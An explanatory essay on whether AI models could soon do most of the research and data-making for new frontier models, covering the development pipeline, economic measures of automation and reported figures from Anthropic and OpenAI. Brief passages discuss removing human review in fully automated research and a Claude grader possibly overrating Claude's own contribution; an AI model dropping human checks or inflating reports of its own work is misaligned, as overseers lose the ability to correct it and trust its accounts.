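# Could AI systems soon do most of the research and make most of the data for new frontier models?

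## How a frontier model is made and what the claim says

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and replace them every few months. The research and development for a new model includes choosing ideas, writing code, building data, running training and analysing the results. For most of the field's history, human researchers and engineers did all of this themselves. They now hand a growing part of it to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

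Some forecasters and AI companies expect the handover to go much further, with existing models doing most of the work of producing new ones within two to three years. How believable this is depends a good deal on what that work consists of.

### From an idea to a released model

The general procedure for making a frontier model is public knowledge, though the exact recipes mostly are not. According to the software company Arize, the big laboratories stopped regularly publishing their methods around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Microsoft's 109-page technical report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 is an exception.

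Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its early training included more mathematics. The researcher tests the idea on two small models that differ only in the amount of early mathematics, because a full-size run would occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months. If the new recipe reaches the same error with half the computing power (compute, for short), it has a compute multiplier of two. Many ideas fail this test. Others improve small models but help less on larger ones, so a careful team repeats the comparison at several sizes before it commits.

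Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data. They gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and decide the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose. *Understanding AI*, a guide for programmers, stresses that this is much harder than copying websites, because a model that learns from poor text makes poor predictions.

Then comes pretraining, the longest and usually the most expensive single run. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the average loss

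$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum. One to which it gave a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. No person has to mark any answers, because the text itself contains them, and this is why ordinary writing could serve as training data in the first place.

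A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training addresses this mainly through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, as the Belfer Center at Harvard defines it, the model learns from many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward those that scored well. Automatic tests can grade a programming task, but a person or another model has to judge an essay. Instruction tuning therefore needs data that includes good answers, while reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a reliable way to recognise good answers.

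Last, the company evaluates the model for ability and danger, decides whether to release it, and keeps it running for customers. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Staff also use what they learn from one model to develop the next. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the usual process as a loop in which researchers enlarge some part of a working system, fix what breaks, and enlarge it again.

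### The inputs and the six phases

All of this consumes researchers' work, data, compute and money. Analysts divide these inputs differently depending on what they want to explain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a model with two inputs, research compute and cognitive labour. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) treats data as a separate factor of production, meaning an input combined with others to make a product. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also follows investment, hardware and energy. Money differs somewhat from the other inputs because it is used to buy them. The boundaries between inputs have also started to blur, since an agent can use compute to write training text that used to need a human author.

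The labour is the hardest input to describe, because "research" covers so many jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from the American government's database of occupations, where the tasks listed for a computer scientist are far too general to help. Its three writers broke the work at a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases. Set beside the jobs that Toner and colleagues list for research scientists and research engineers, the phases look roughly like this:

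| Phase | Typical tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Decide | Rank research ideas; divide compute among projects |
| Design | Form a hypothesis; plan an experiment or a benchmark |
| Build | Write the experiment's code; assemble datasets and practice environments |
| Run | Watch training runs and rescue them; keep the computing cluster and the public service working |
| Analyse | Interpret results, including unexpected ones |
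| Communicate | Write up the main findings for colleagues |

In the mathematics example, deciding whether to use any chips to test the hunch belongs to the first phase, and restarting the small model's training after a crash belongs to the fourth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same work into two broader categories, engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (which experiments to run, what the results mean, what to try next).

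Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. A rating of 3 means AI does large pieces of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the writers' own estimates, which they describe as subjective.

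A count of tasks can mislead in other ways too. Choosing which training recipe to scale up and repairing a crashed run may each be one item on the list, but choosing the wrong recipe can waste months of compute. Some tasks may disappear, because agents that share information directly might never need a summary memo. Epoch AI concedes that future systems could make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case the list would omit the work that mattered.

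### A weak form and a strong form

Some versions of the prediction that AI models will produce new models are much stronger than others, and people often treat evidence for one version as evidence for another.

In the weak form of the claim, models do most of the research work and make most of the training data, while people set the direction. This is close to one of the futures Anthropic describes, in which AI development becomes largely automated but humans still choose the lines of research and judge the results. On Epoch AI's scale, most tasks would be at 4. For example, a person might ask for a successor that is better at mathematics for the same compute. Agents would come up with fifty ideas, including early mathematics, train the small models, write the extra text and make a recommendation, which a person would accept or reject.

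Laboratories already work this way on some projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which people chose a problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rule, and agents designed every experiment. *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the industry similarly: AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, and people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. So the weak form differs from the present mainly in extent. The difference is still considerable, if Anthropic's own count is a guide. In September 2026 the company said its model Claude led 26% of its model research and development, where "led" means roughly what Epoch AI means by a 4.

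In the strong form of the claim, a model builds its successor with no people involved. Clark calls this "no-human-involved AI R&D", but his definition requires only a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Clark's forecast could therefore come true while people still direct the work, because a company with such a system might keep its staff in charge of every important decision, out of caution or because the law required it.

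"No people" also applies only to the core research. Toner and colleagues point out that a laboratory depends on raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware, all of which fall outside it. The strong form could hold in a company that still employed hundreds of people to finance its data centres and keep them powered.

If the successor then builds its own successor, and so on, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both reserve the term for full automation, but *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some companies apply it to any use of AI to help improve AI. By that looser definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers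 have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A company's announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun therefore means little until the company explains how much of the work people still do.

Another way to state the claim, in economic terms, is that AI models become the "primary factor of production" for new AI models. This fits the weak form better than the strong one, because a primary input need not be the only input.

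### Automation and speed

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned that this machine and its successors would design all later machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

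Good's argument makes one claim about who does the designing and another about how fast the designs improve. The first can be true without the second. Suppose the first model built entirely by AI takes twelve months, and each later generation takes 70% as long as the one before. The intervals shrink to 8.4 months, then 5.9, and in theory an endless series of generations fits into 40 months. This would be an intelligence explosion. If the easy improvements run out instead and each generation takes 20% longer than the last, the intervals grow to 14.4 months, then 17.3, and there is no explosion even though AI still does all the work.

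Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which progress may be very rapid while people remain central because each advance needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Fast progress would therefore be poor evidence that people were no longer involved in the research.

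Most specialists take seriously the idea that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, without treating it as certain. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said it could. Whitfill and Wu say the likelihood of a rapid explosion driven by software alone is intensely debated. Much of that debate is about whether more AI labour is any use without more chips for experiments.

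### What the claim needs

With speed set aside, the claim still rests on several premises, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. AI can do the engineering. This has been the least disputed premise for some time. The researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) already judged engineering tasks easier to automate than the generation of ideas, and Clark now thinks that AI can automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it.

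2. AI can choose and invent research. The strong form needs this in full. The weak form needs less, because people keep the direction, but agents must still pick sensible next steps inside a project. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas and argues that it may not have to, since breakthroughs such as the transformer (the design behind current language models) come years apart and most progress comes from enlarging and repairing. Anthropic makes the same argument, but Clark co-wrote that piece, so the two hardly count as independent support. The main reason for doubt is that the tasks AI has mastered so far may be unusually easy to specify and check. Success at those would then reveal little about the rest.

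3. AI can make the data. A model that writes text for its successor has to supply something from which the successor can learn more than the writer already knew. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this where a dependable grader exists, because the grader adds information that the model lacked. But then somebody, or some model, has to build the tasks and the graders.

4. Neither compute nor human review holds the work back. Agents, experiments and the final training run all compete for the same chips. Review is a separate limit, and Anthropic has already met it: as Claude produced more code, the human reading of that code became a bottleneck. In the weak form this limit never quite goes away, because people still judge the results. The strong form removes it by giving up the check.

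5. All of this happens within two to three years. Clark gives the strong form a better than even chance by the end of 2028, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March of that year. A sceptic about the date need not be a sceptic about anything else on the list. Somebody could grant every other premise and still expect the handover in the 2030s, because the last few tasks took longer than the first fifty.

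## What it means to be the primary factor of production

Calling AI models the primary factor of production for new AI models means ranking them above the other inputs, and that ranking depends on what we measure.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. A bakery with ten bakers and one small oven gains little from an eleventh baker but a lot from a second oven. The factor share of an input is the fraction of all income, or of all spending, that goes to it. Labour's share of income in American business fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, according to the data company Haver Analytics.

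If a company pays for every input at the rate that one more unit would be worth, the share of input $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{MP_i\,X_i}{\sum_j MP_j\,X_j}$$

where $X_i$ is the quantity of the input and $MP_i$ is its marginal product. So quantity alone settles nothing. A company can use an enormous amount of something that has a tiny share, because one more unit of it would add almost nothing.

### Whether an AI researcher is labour, capital or compute

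An agent that designs and runs experiments does a researcher's job, so it looks like labour. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, counts agents this way when it predicts that each laboratory's effective "workforce" will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Whitfill and Wu do the same in their equations. They imagine an AI that can fully stand in for a human researcher, and write the laboratory's total cognitive labour as

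$$L_{\text{total}} = H + \frac{A\,K}{c}$$

where $H$ is human labour, $K$ is the compute available for running the AI, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, and $c$ is the compute that one copy needs. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough compute for 50,000 copies would have 51,000 researchers.

Nobody pays an AI agent a wage. The company owns the model, can copy it for almost nothing, and buys or rents the chips, so the agent counts as capital in the accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) takes this view, treating compute spending as capital and salaries as labour.

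Much of a laboratory's compute does not do researchers' work. A company that employed only human researchers would still need chips for experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the inputs to better algorithms into human labour, compute for experiments, and compute for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Only inference compute runs AI researchers. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only around a third of the cost of training models, so counting all compute as "AI" would make AI the main input even when people still did nearly all the research.

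An agent does the work of labour, costs money as capital does, and is limited in number by inference compute. The claim about AI building AI concerns who does the work, so the sensible comparison is between human and machine work, with experimental compute as a separate input that both need.

Adding up researchers also leads to an implausible conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if researchers add up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million agents are equivalent to a million researchers only on tasks the agents can do.

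### Five tests

"Primary" could mean at least five things:

- Tasks: AI does most of the items on a list of research tasks.
- Hours: AI puts in most of the working time.
- Spending: most of the research budget pays for AI.
- One more unit: adding AI raises output more than adding people does.
- Indispensability: without AI, output stops.

The weak form of the claim, in which models do most of the work under human direction, mostly concerns tasks and hours. The strong form concerns whether people are indispensable, and it requires that research can go on without them.

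Hours of work are hard to count when an agent works faster than a person. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude took about two hours to track down a fault that would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. This could count as two hours of work or about twenty. Counting the agent's own hours makes a faster agent look less important, so the human time it replaces is probably the better measure, although somebody has to estimate it.

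The one-more-unit test works if it compares how much output would rise with 1% more human work and with 1% more machine work. Comparing one more person with one more agent is unfair if a company can run a thousand agents for the price of the person. Comparing one more dollar spent on each doesn't help either, because a laboratory that spends sensibly keeps moving money toward whichever input gives more for the last dollar, until the two are equal. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a laboratory that minimises its costs, the effects of the 1% increases are proportional to the shares of spending, so the spending test and the one-more-unit test give the same answer. If the laboratory spends badly, the two tests can disagree, though its spending still shows what its managers believe about the value of each input.

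Indispensability is the odd one out because several inputs can pass at once. A laboratory would also stop without electricity.

### When machine work becomes plentiful

How these tests come out depends heavily on how easily machine work can replace human work. The standard way to write this down is the constant-elasticity production function

$$Y=\left(aL^{\rho}+(1-a)M^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

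where $Y$ is research output, $L$ is human work, $M$ is machine work, and $a$ is the weight on human work. The number $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, the scarce input holds back output. Above 1, the plentiful input can largely take its place. At exactly 1 the formula becomes $Y=L^{a}M^{1-a}$. If each input earns its marginal product, the human share of the value is

$$S_L=\frac{aL^{\rho}}{aL^{\rho}+(1-a)M^{\rho}}$$

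With $a=0.5$ and one unit of each kind of work, output is 1 and people earn half of it, whatever $\sigma$ is. Suppose machine work then rises to 100 units while human work stays at 1. If $\sigma=0.5$, $\rho$ is −1, the human term is 0.5 and the machine term is 0.005, so the human share is 0.5/0.505, or 99%. The other columns below apply the same formula to new quantities.

| $\sigma$ | Output | Human share | Output if human work doubles | Output if machine work doubles | Output with no human work |
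| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.92 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 32.6 | 57.3 | 25 |

In every row, machines supply 100 of the 101 units of work. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the hundredfold increase in machine work slightly less than doubles output, and no further increase could push output above 2. When $\sigma$ is 2, the laboratory could dismiss all its staff and lose only 17% of its output.

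The essay *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains the bottom row. When firms can easily substitute capital for labor, the return on each unit of capital falls proportionally less than the quantity of capital grows. In the example with $\sigma=2$, the hundredfold increase lowers the value of one more unit of machine work only from 0.5 to 0.275, so the total paid to machines rises. With $\sigma=0.5$, that value falls about 2,500-fold, far more than the quantity grew, and the machine share collapses.

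A small human share doesn't have to mean low pay. With $\sigma=2$, people's share falls from 50% to 9% while the value of one more unit of human work rises from 0.5 to 2.75. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of the whole economy will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise.

Nobody has a good measurement of $\sigma$ for human and machine researchers. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates are for cognitive labour and research compute, a different pair of inputs.

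### Amdahl's law and the last few tasks

The formula above keeps the weight $a$ fixed, as though people and machines would always have the same kinds of work to do. Automation also moves tasks from one to the other. The simplest way to see what follows is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a job. If a fraction $p$ of the job becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

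$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 95 days of the work instantly. Five days remain, so the project can go at most 20 times faster, and people do all the work that still takes time. If AI instead does its share ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, which is about 7 times faster.

AI has clearly passed the tasks test here, but someone timing the work in the laboratory would find people doing all of it. Counting hours worked now gives the opposite answer to counting the hours of human work that AI replaces.

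An online discussion, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, considers a more extreme case in which AI is far better than people at 150 research activities, moderately better at 40, and little or no better at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster. The discussion also acknowledges that this is too simple, because an AI that chose experiments very well could partly make up for running them slowly.

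The law also assumes the remaining human work stays the same size. It may shrink if agents learn to present their results so that a person can check them quickly. At Anthropic, some of it has grown. Code is waiting in a queue for human review, and the company says its staff and their models now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Tadepalli joins Amdahl's law to the elasticity of substitution. In this model AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, $L$ human researchers do the rest, and the most research that the laboratory can produce, even with unlimited machine work, is

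$$\bar R = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

for $\sigma$ below 1. With $\alpha=0.95$ and $\sigma$ close to zero, the ceiling is 20 times what the people could do alone, exactly as in Amdahl's law. The people leave the automated tasks and crowd into the remaining twentieth, where each task gets 20 times the usual effort. With $\sigma=0.5$ the ceiling is 400 times, because abundant machine work on the other tasks partly makes up for what is still scarce.

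The tests can give very different results in the same model. If machines supply 100 times as much work as people and $\sigma$ stays at 0.5, people still account for 99% of the value when AI can do half of the tasks. Their share falls to 22% when AI can do 95% of the tasks and to 1% when it can do 99%. The even split comes at about 91%. On these assumptions, AI would do most of the tasks long before it accounted for most of the value, and the change from mostly human to mostly machine value would happen within the last tenth of the tasks. The exact figures deserve little weight, since Tadepalli treats all tasks as equally important and leaves out the compute for experiments and training.

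This also makes progress hard to track. Chan and colleagues warn that research could be largely automated while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limited its pace. Measurements would then show extensive automation but little acceleration. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured level of automation.

### Compilers, a million agents and a signature

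Compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into instructions a processor can run, write nearly all machine code, but nobody calls them the primary producer of software. They replace an enormous amount of human labour, and modern software could hardly exist without them. But many are free, and a second copy adds nothing, so they fail the tests of how much is spent on a factor and how much one more unit of it adds.

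A less formal reason is that the programmer has already decided what the program will do, and the compiler translates those decisions into another notation. Chan and colleagues find the comparison hopeful because programming languages let people write more complex software than they could in assembly, a notation close to the processor's own instructions, and the software still behaves roughly as they intended. The comparison fits agents less well the more they decide for themselves. Choosing a method used to be part of a programmer's job, but Anthropic says that in engineering its staff still supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

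Lists of tasks have a weakness too, because people stop thinking of something as a task once a machine does it reliably. Translating a program into machine instructions was once somebody's job, but compilers now do it and nobody lists it. Chan and colleagues see the same problem in staff surveys, where researchers may not report time saved on work they no longer regard as theirs.

Suppose ten people in a laboratory direct a million agents. The people together work perhaps 20,000 hours a year, while the agents, running day and night, work almost nine billion. AI does far more of the tasks and hours, but whether adding more AI raises output more than adding people depends on $\sigma$. With ten units of human work, a million units of machine work and equal weights in the production function, a $\sigma$ of 0.5 means that an eleventh director raises output by about 10%, and another 100,000 agents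 add almost nothing. If $\sigma$ is 2, the extra agents raise output by about 10% and the eleventh director adds about 0.03%.

An outsider could tell these laboratories apart by looking at pay. A company that gained 10% from one more director would offer an enormous salary to get one, and ten such salaries could then rival the cost of a million agents. Spending is therefore more informative than headcount. Pay might understate the directors' value if they could not easily leave, but it would still be higher where they were more valuable.

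In the last case, an AI model does everything needed to produce a new model except give the final approval. The company cannot release the new model until a person signs, so that person is indispensable. But this doesn't make them the main producer, just as a planning office that must approve every new house isn't the main builder. Their contribution depends on whether the approval changes the result. If a reviewer understands ten proposals and rejects three of them, people still steer the research, as in the weak form of the claim. A reviewer who signs all ten without reading them only delays the release. The company could drop that signature without changing the new model, so this case is effectively the strong form.

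### What a laboratory could measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research and development, grouped by how companies would collect the data. Nine of them can also be used for the five tests.

| Test | Metrics | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | AI scores on research tasks; staff reports of how they use AI | Scores show what AI could do, which may differ from what it does at work |
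| Hours | Researchers' time on each activity; number of researchers | Neither counts the agents' hours |
| Spending | Capital share of research spending; division of compute among uses | Larger training runs can raise the capital share without any automation |
| One more unit | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | The estimates cover all use of AI, where the test asks about a little more of it |
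| Indispensability | Results of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI may do without approval | Written rules may differ from practice |

The other five cover how fast training becomes more efficient, misbehaviour by AI systems, defects in their work, and how well people catch the misbehaviour and defects.

The capital share is the closest of these to an economist's idea of a primary factor. Chan and colleagues define it as

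$$\text{capital share}=\frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}}\times 100$$

Companies could report their capital share with little extra work because they already keep the necessary accounts, but the figure is easy to misread. If a laboratory spends \$6 billion on research compute, \$3 billion on staff and \$1 billion on other things, its capital share is 60%. If it then doubles its compute budget to run larger experiments, all designed by people, the share rises to 75% even though AI has not taken over any of the work. Changes in chip prices can also move the share.

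Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the division of compute, which would separate compute used by agents from compute used for experiments. The spending test requires this division, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

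Records of how researchers spend their time would be harder to collect but easier to interpret. Chan and colleagues imagine software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation. The number of researchers is a less reliable measure, because people can become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, and a company may keep hiring until the last bottleneck disappears.

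The most useful metric for the signature case is the survey on high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run. It would ask whether AI produced the options, whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes, and what oversight they exercised. A list of permissions would not show this, because people may give the required approval with little scrutiny.

The one-more-unit test has the weakest support. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to improve it, in which a laboratory asks its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Randomly giving teams different amounts of each would be more convincing but far more expensive. Either method could also compare the effect of adding people with the effect of adding agents.

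Even if a laboratory's capital share were near 100%, its production would still depend on human labour, because part of what it pays for chips becomes the wages of the people who make them. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which traces spending through the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines could reproduce themselves without any human labour, which is how Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) describes the full automation of production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows this measure for electronics manufacturing, where the share was flat or falling slightly in July 2026.

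## How much of the work AI does inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how much their own models contribute to research and development. Most of the figures are high and rose steeply during the year. Several sound alike but measure different things, so it matters how each company arrived at them.

### Code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, but that is a looser estimate that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure comes from a count of lines and is probably a little low, because the company's system doesn't credit Claude with every line it wrote. The uncredited lines also include some that other programs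 generated automatically, so people typed less than a fifth of the code, perhaps much less.

A line written by an AI agent counts the same toward AI's share of code whether an engineer explained it in detail or asked for a whole program in one sentence. The share therefore doesn't show whether the engineer or the agent worked out what to write.

It also doesn't measure the code's value. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, and staff polled in March put their own gain at about four times. An October 2026 study of Anthropic's workplace found a similar gap between code and other kinds of output. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, code commits (saved packages of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1 times between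 December 2025 and May 2026, while deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times. The comparison is loose because selling is a different job, but closed deals measure results more directly than commits do.

The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period. The amount of code rose sharply after engineers adopted the agents, which makes it more likely that the agents caused the increase, although early adopters may differ from those who wait.

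Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done before. In a 2025 survey, staff at Anthropic estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. This can distort any measure of AI's share. Suppose people in a laboratory complete 100 tasks a month, and agents then start making 300 small repairs a month that had never been worth anyone's time. AI's share of the tasks rises from zero to 75%, even though people still do the same 100 tasks.

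Measuring the human time that agents replace only partly solves this problem. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would presumably never have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so crediting Claude with four years of research labour would be too generous.

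### How often agents succeed

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code finishes what an engineer asks for. A Claude model reads the record of each session and counts a success only if the agent clearly did the job without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such problem was a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes.

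In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sorts the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long they would have taken a person. The company reports that it met its September deadline for building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

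OpenAI and Anthropic define success differently. If agents finish 80 out of 100 tasks, but a person had to correct them along the way in 45 of those 80, the success rate is 80% under OpenAI's rule, which allows corrections, and 35% under Anthropic's, which doesn't. Anthropic's 76% is therefore more impressive than a 76% from OpenAI would be, provided the Claude judge applies the rule strictly.

OpenAI's figure measures how often people had to step in, but not how long they spent. A researcher who spends two minutes redirecting an agent and gets back six hours' worth of work has still handed over nearly all the labour. The figure also excludes tasks whose outcome an AI classifier couldn't establish, which are probably common in research.

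Standard tests avoid some of these problems because every model is given the same task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

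Claude's speedup on the same test rose from 3-fold one year to 52-fold the next, which is strong evidence that it became much better at optimising code toward a fixed target. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its real models 52 times faster, because the result depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the obvious waste from a frontier company's main training code. The human comparison covers only one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a month.

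CORE-Bench tests a task closer to science. A model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the code to reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, their scores were so close to perfect that the test could no longer separate good models from better ones. Reproducing a paper is necessary groundwork for research, but it doesn't require the model to choose the question or the method.

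### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the broadest measurement of actual use. It introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, with levels labelled AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
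| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from nothing, through occasional lookups and polishing, to real help with parts of a task that a person drives | Under 10% |
| AL3 | Large pieces of the task under close human direction | About 64% or more |
| AL4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises | About 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person in the loop | None |

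Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", was under 1% in February 2026. Many accounts of the index cite a figure of "over 90%", which is the share of work at AL3 or above. That figure is unrelated to the 90% that Anthropic's leaders have estimated for code.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind an automation level.

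Claude thus gathered the evidence about its own work, and another copy or version of Claude graded it. This grader could overrate Claude's contribution or miss what people contributed without writing it down. Anthropic concedes that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk and that the industry has no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is probably more trustworthy than the level, since a constant bias would affect both months. But a grader that scored borderline cases too generously would exaggerate the rise once many tasks had become borderline.

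The scale can make gradual progress look sudden. If most of a laboratory's tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would have raised many of them to AL4 within a few months, even though the work had changed only a little. This may partly explain why the share of tasks at AL4 jumped from under 1% to 26%.

The index may also undercount the choosing and judging that people still do, because this work is less likely to leave a written record. A bug leaves messages, code and test results, but a researcher who abandons an idea on the walk home leaves nothing for Claude to find. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that the list of tasks dates from July 2026, while the company's chart goes back to August 2025. If some of the tasks exist only because agents made them easy to do, the list fits the most recent months better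 than the early ones.

The lack of any work at AL5 also depends on how that level is defined. Epoch AI's top rating allows a little human involvement, but in Mint's account of the index, an AI at AL5 would find the problem, choose a response, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human help. A less strict rater might give a 5 to some of the work that Anthropic places at AL4.

### Hours worked and hours spent waiting

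Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means 24.8 hours per human workday, summed over all the agents a researcher starts and all the agents those start in turn. If three agents attempt the same repair and the researcher discards two of the attempts, the hours of all three count.

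Anthropic's October study gives much higher ratios. Its four writers include two economists at Anthropic, a professor at MIT and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In March 2026, agents began working more hours than people at the company. By August, the agents that employees direct in interactive sessions were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research organisations. Unlike the March comparison, the August figure leaves out agents that run on their own, so the August total would be higher.

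Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in these interactive sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval. If the agents' working hours include the waiting, six hours of sessions contain only about 1.2 hours of work. The same adjustment would lower the research organisations' ratio from 19 to 3.8, not far from OpenAI's 3.1. If the working hours exclude the waiting, employees must have about 30 hours of sessions open for every hour they work. That is possible for someone who leaves many sessions open overnight, but it seems high for an average.

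Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, describes the 80% differently, as the share of session delays that result from waiting for people. If delays took up a tenth of session time, waiting for people would take up 8% of it.
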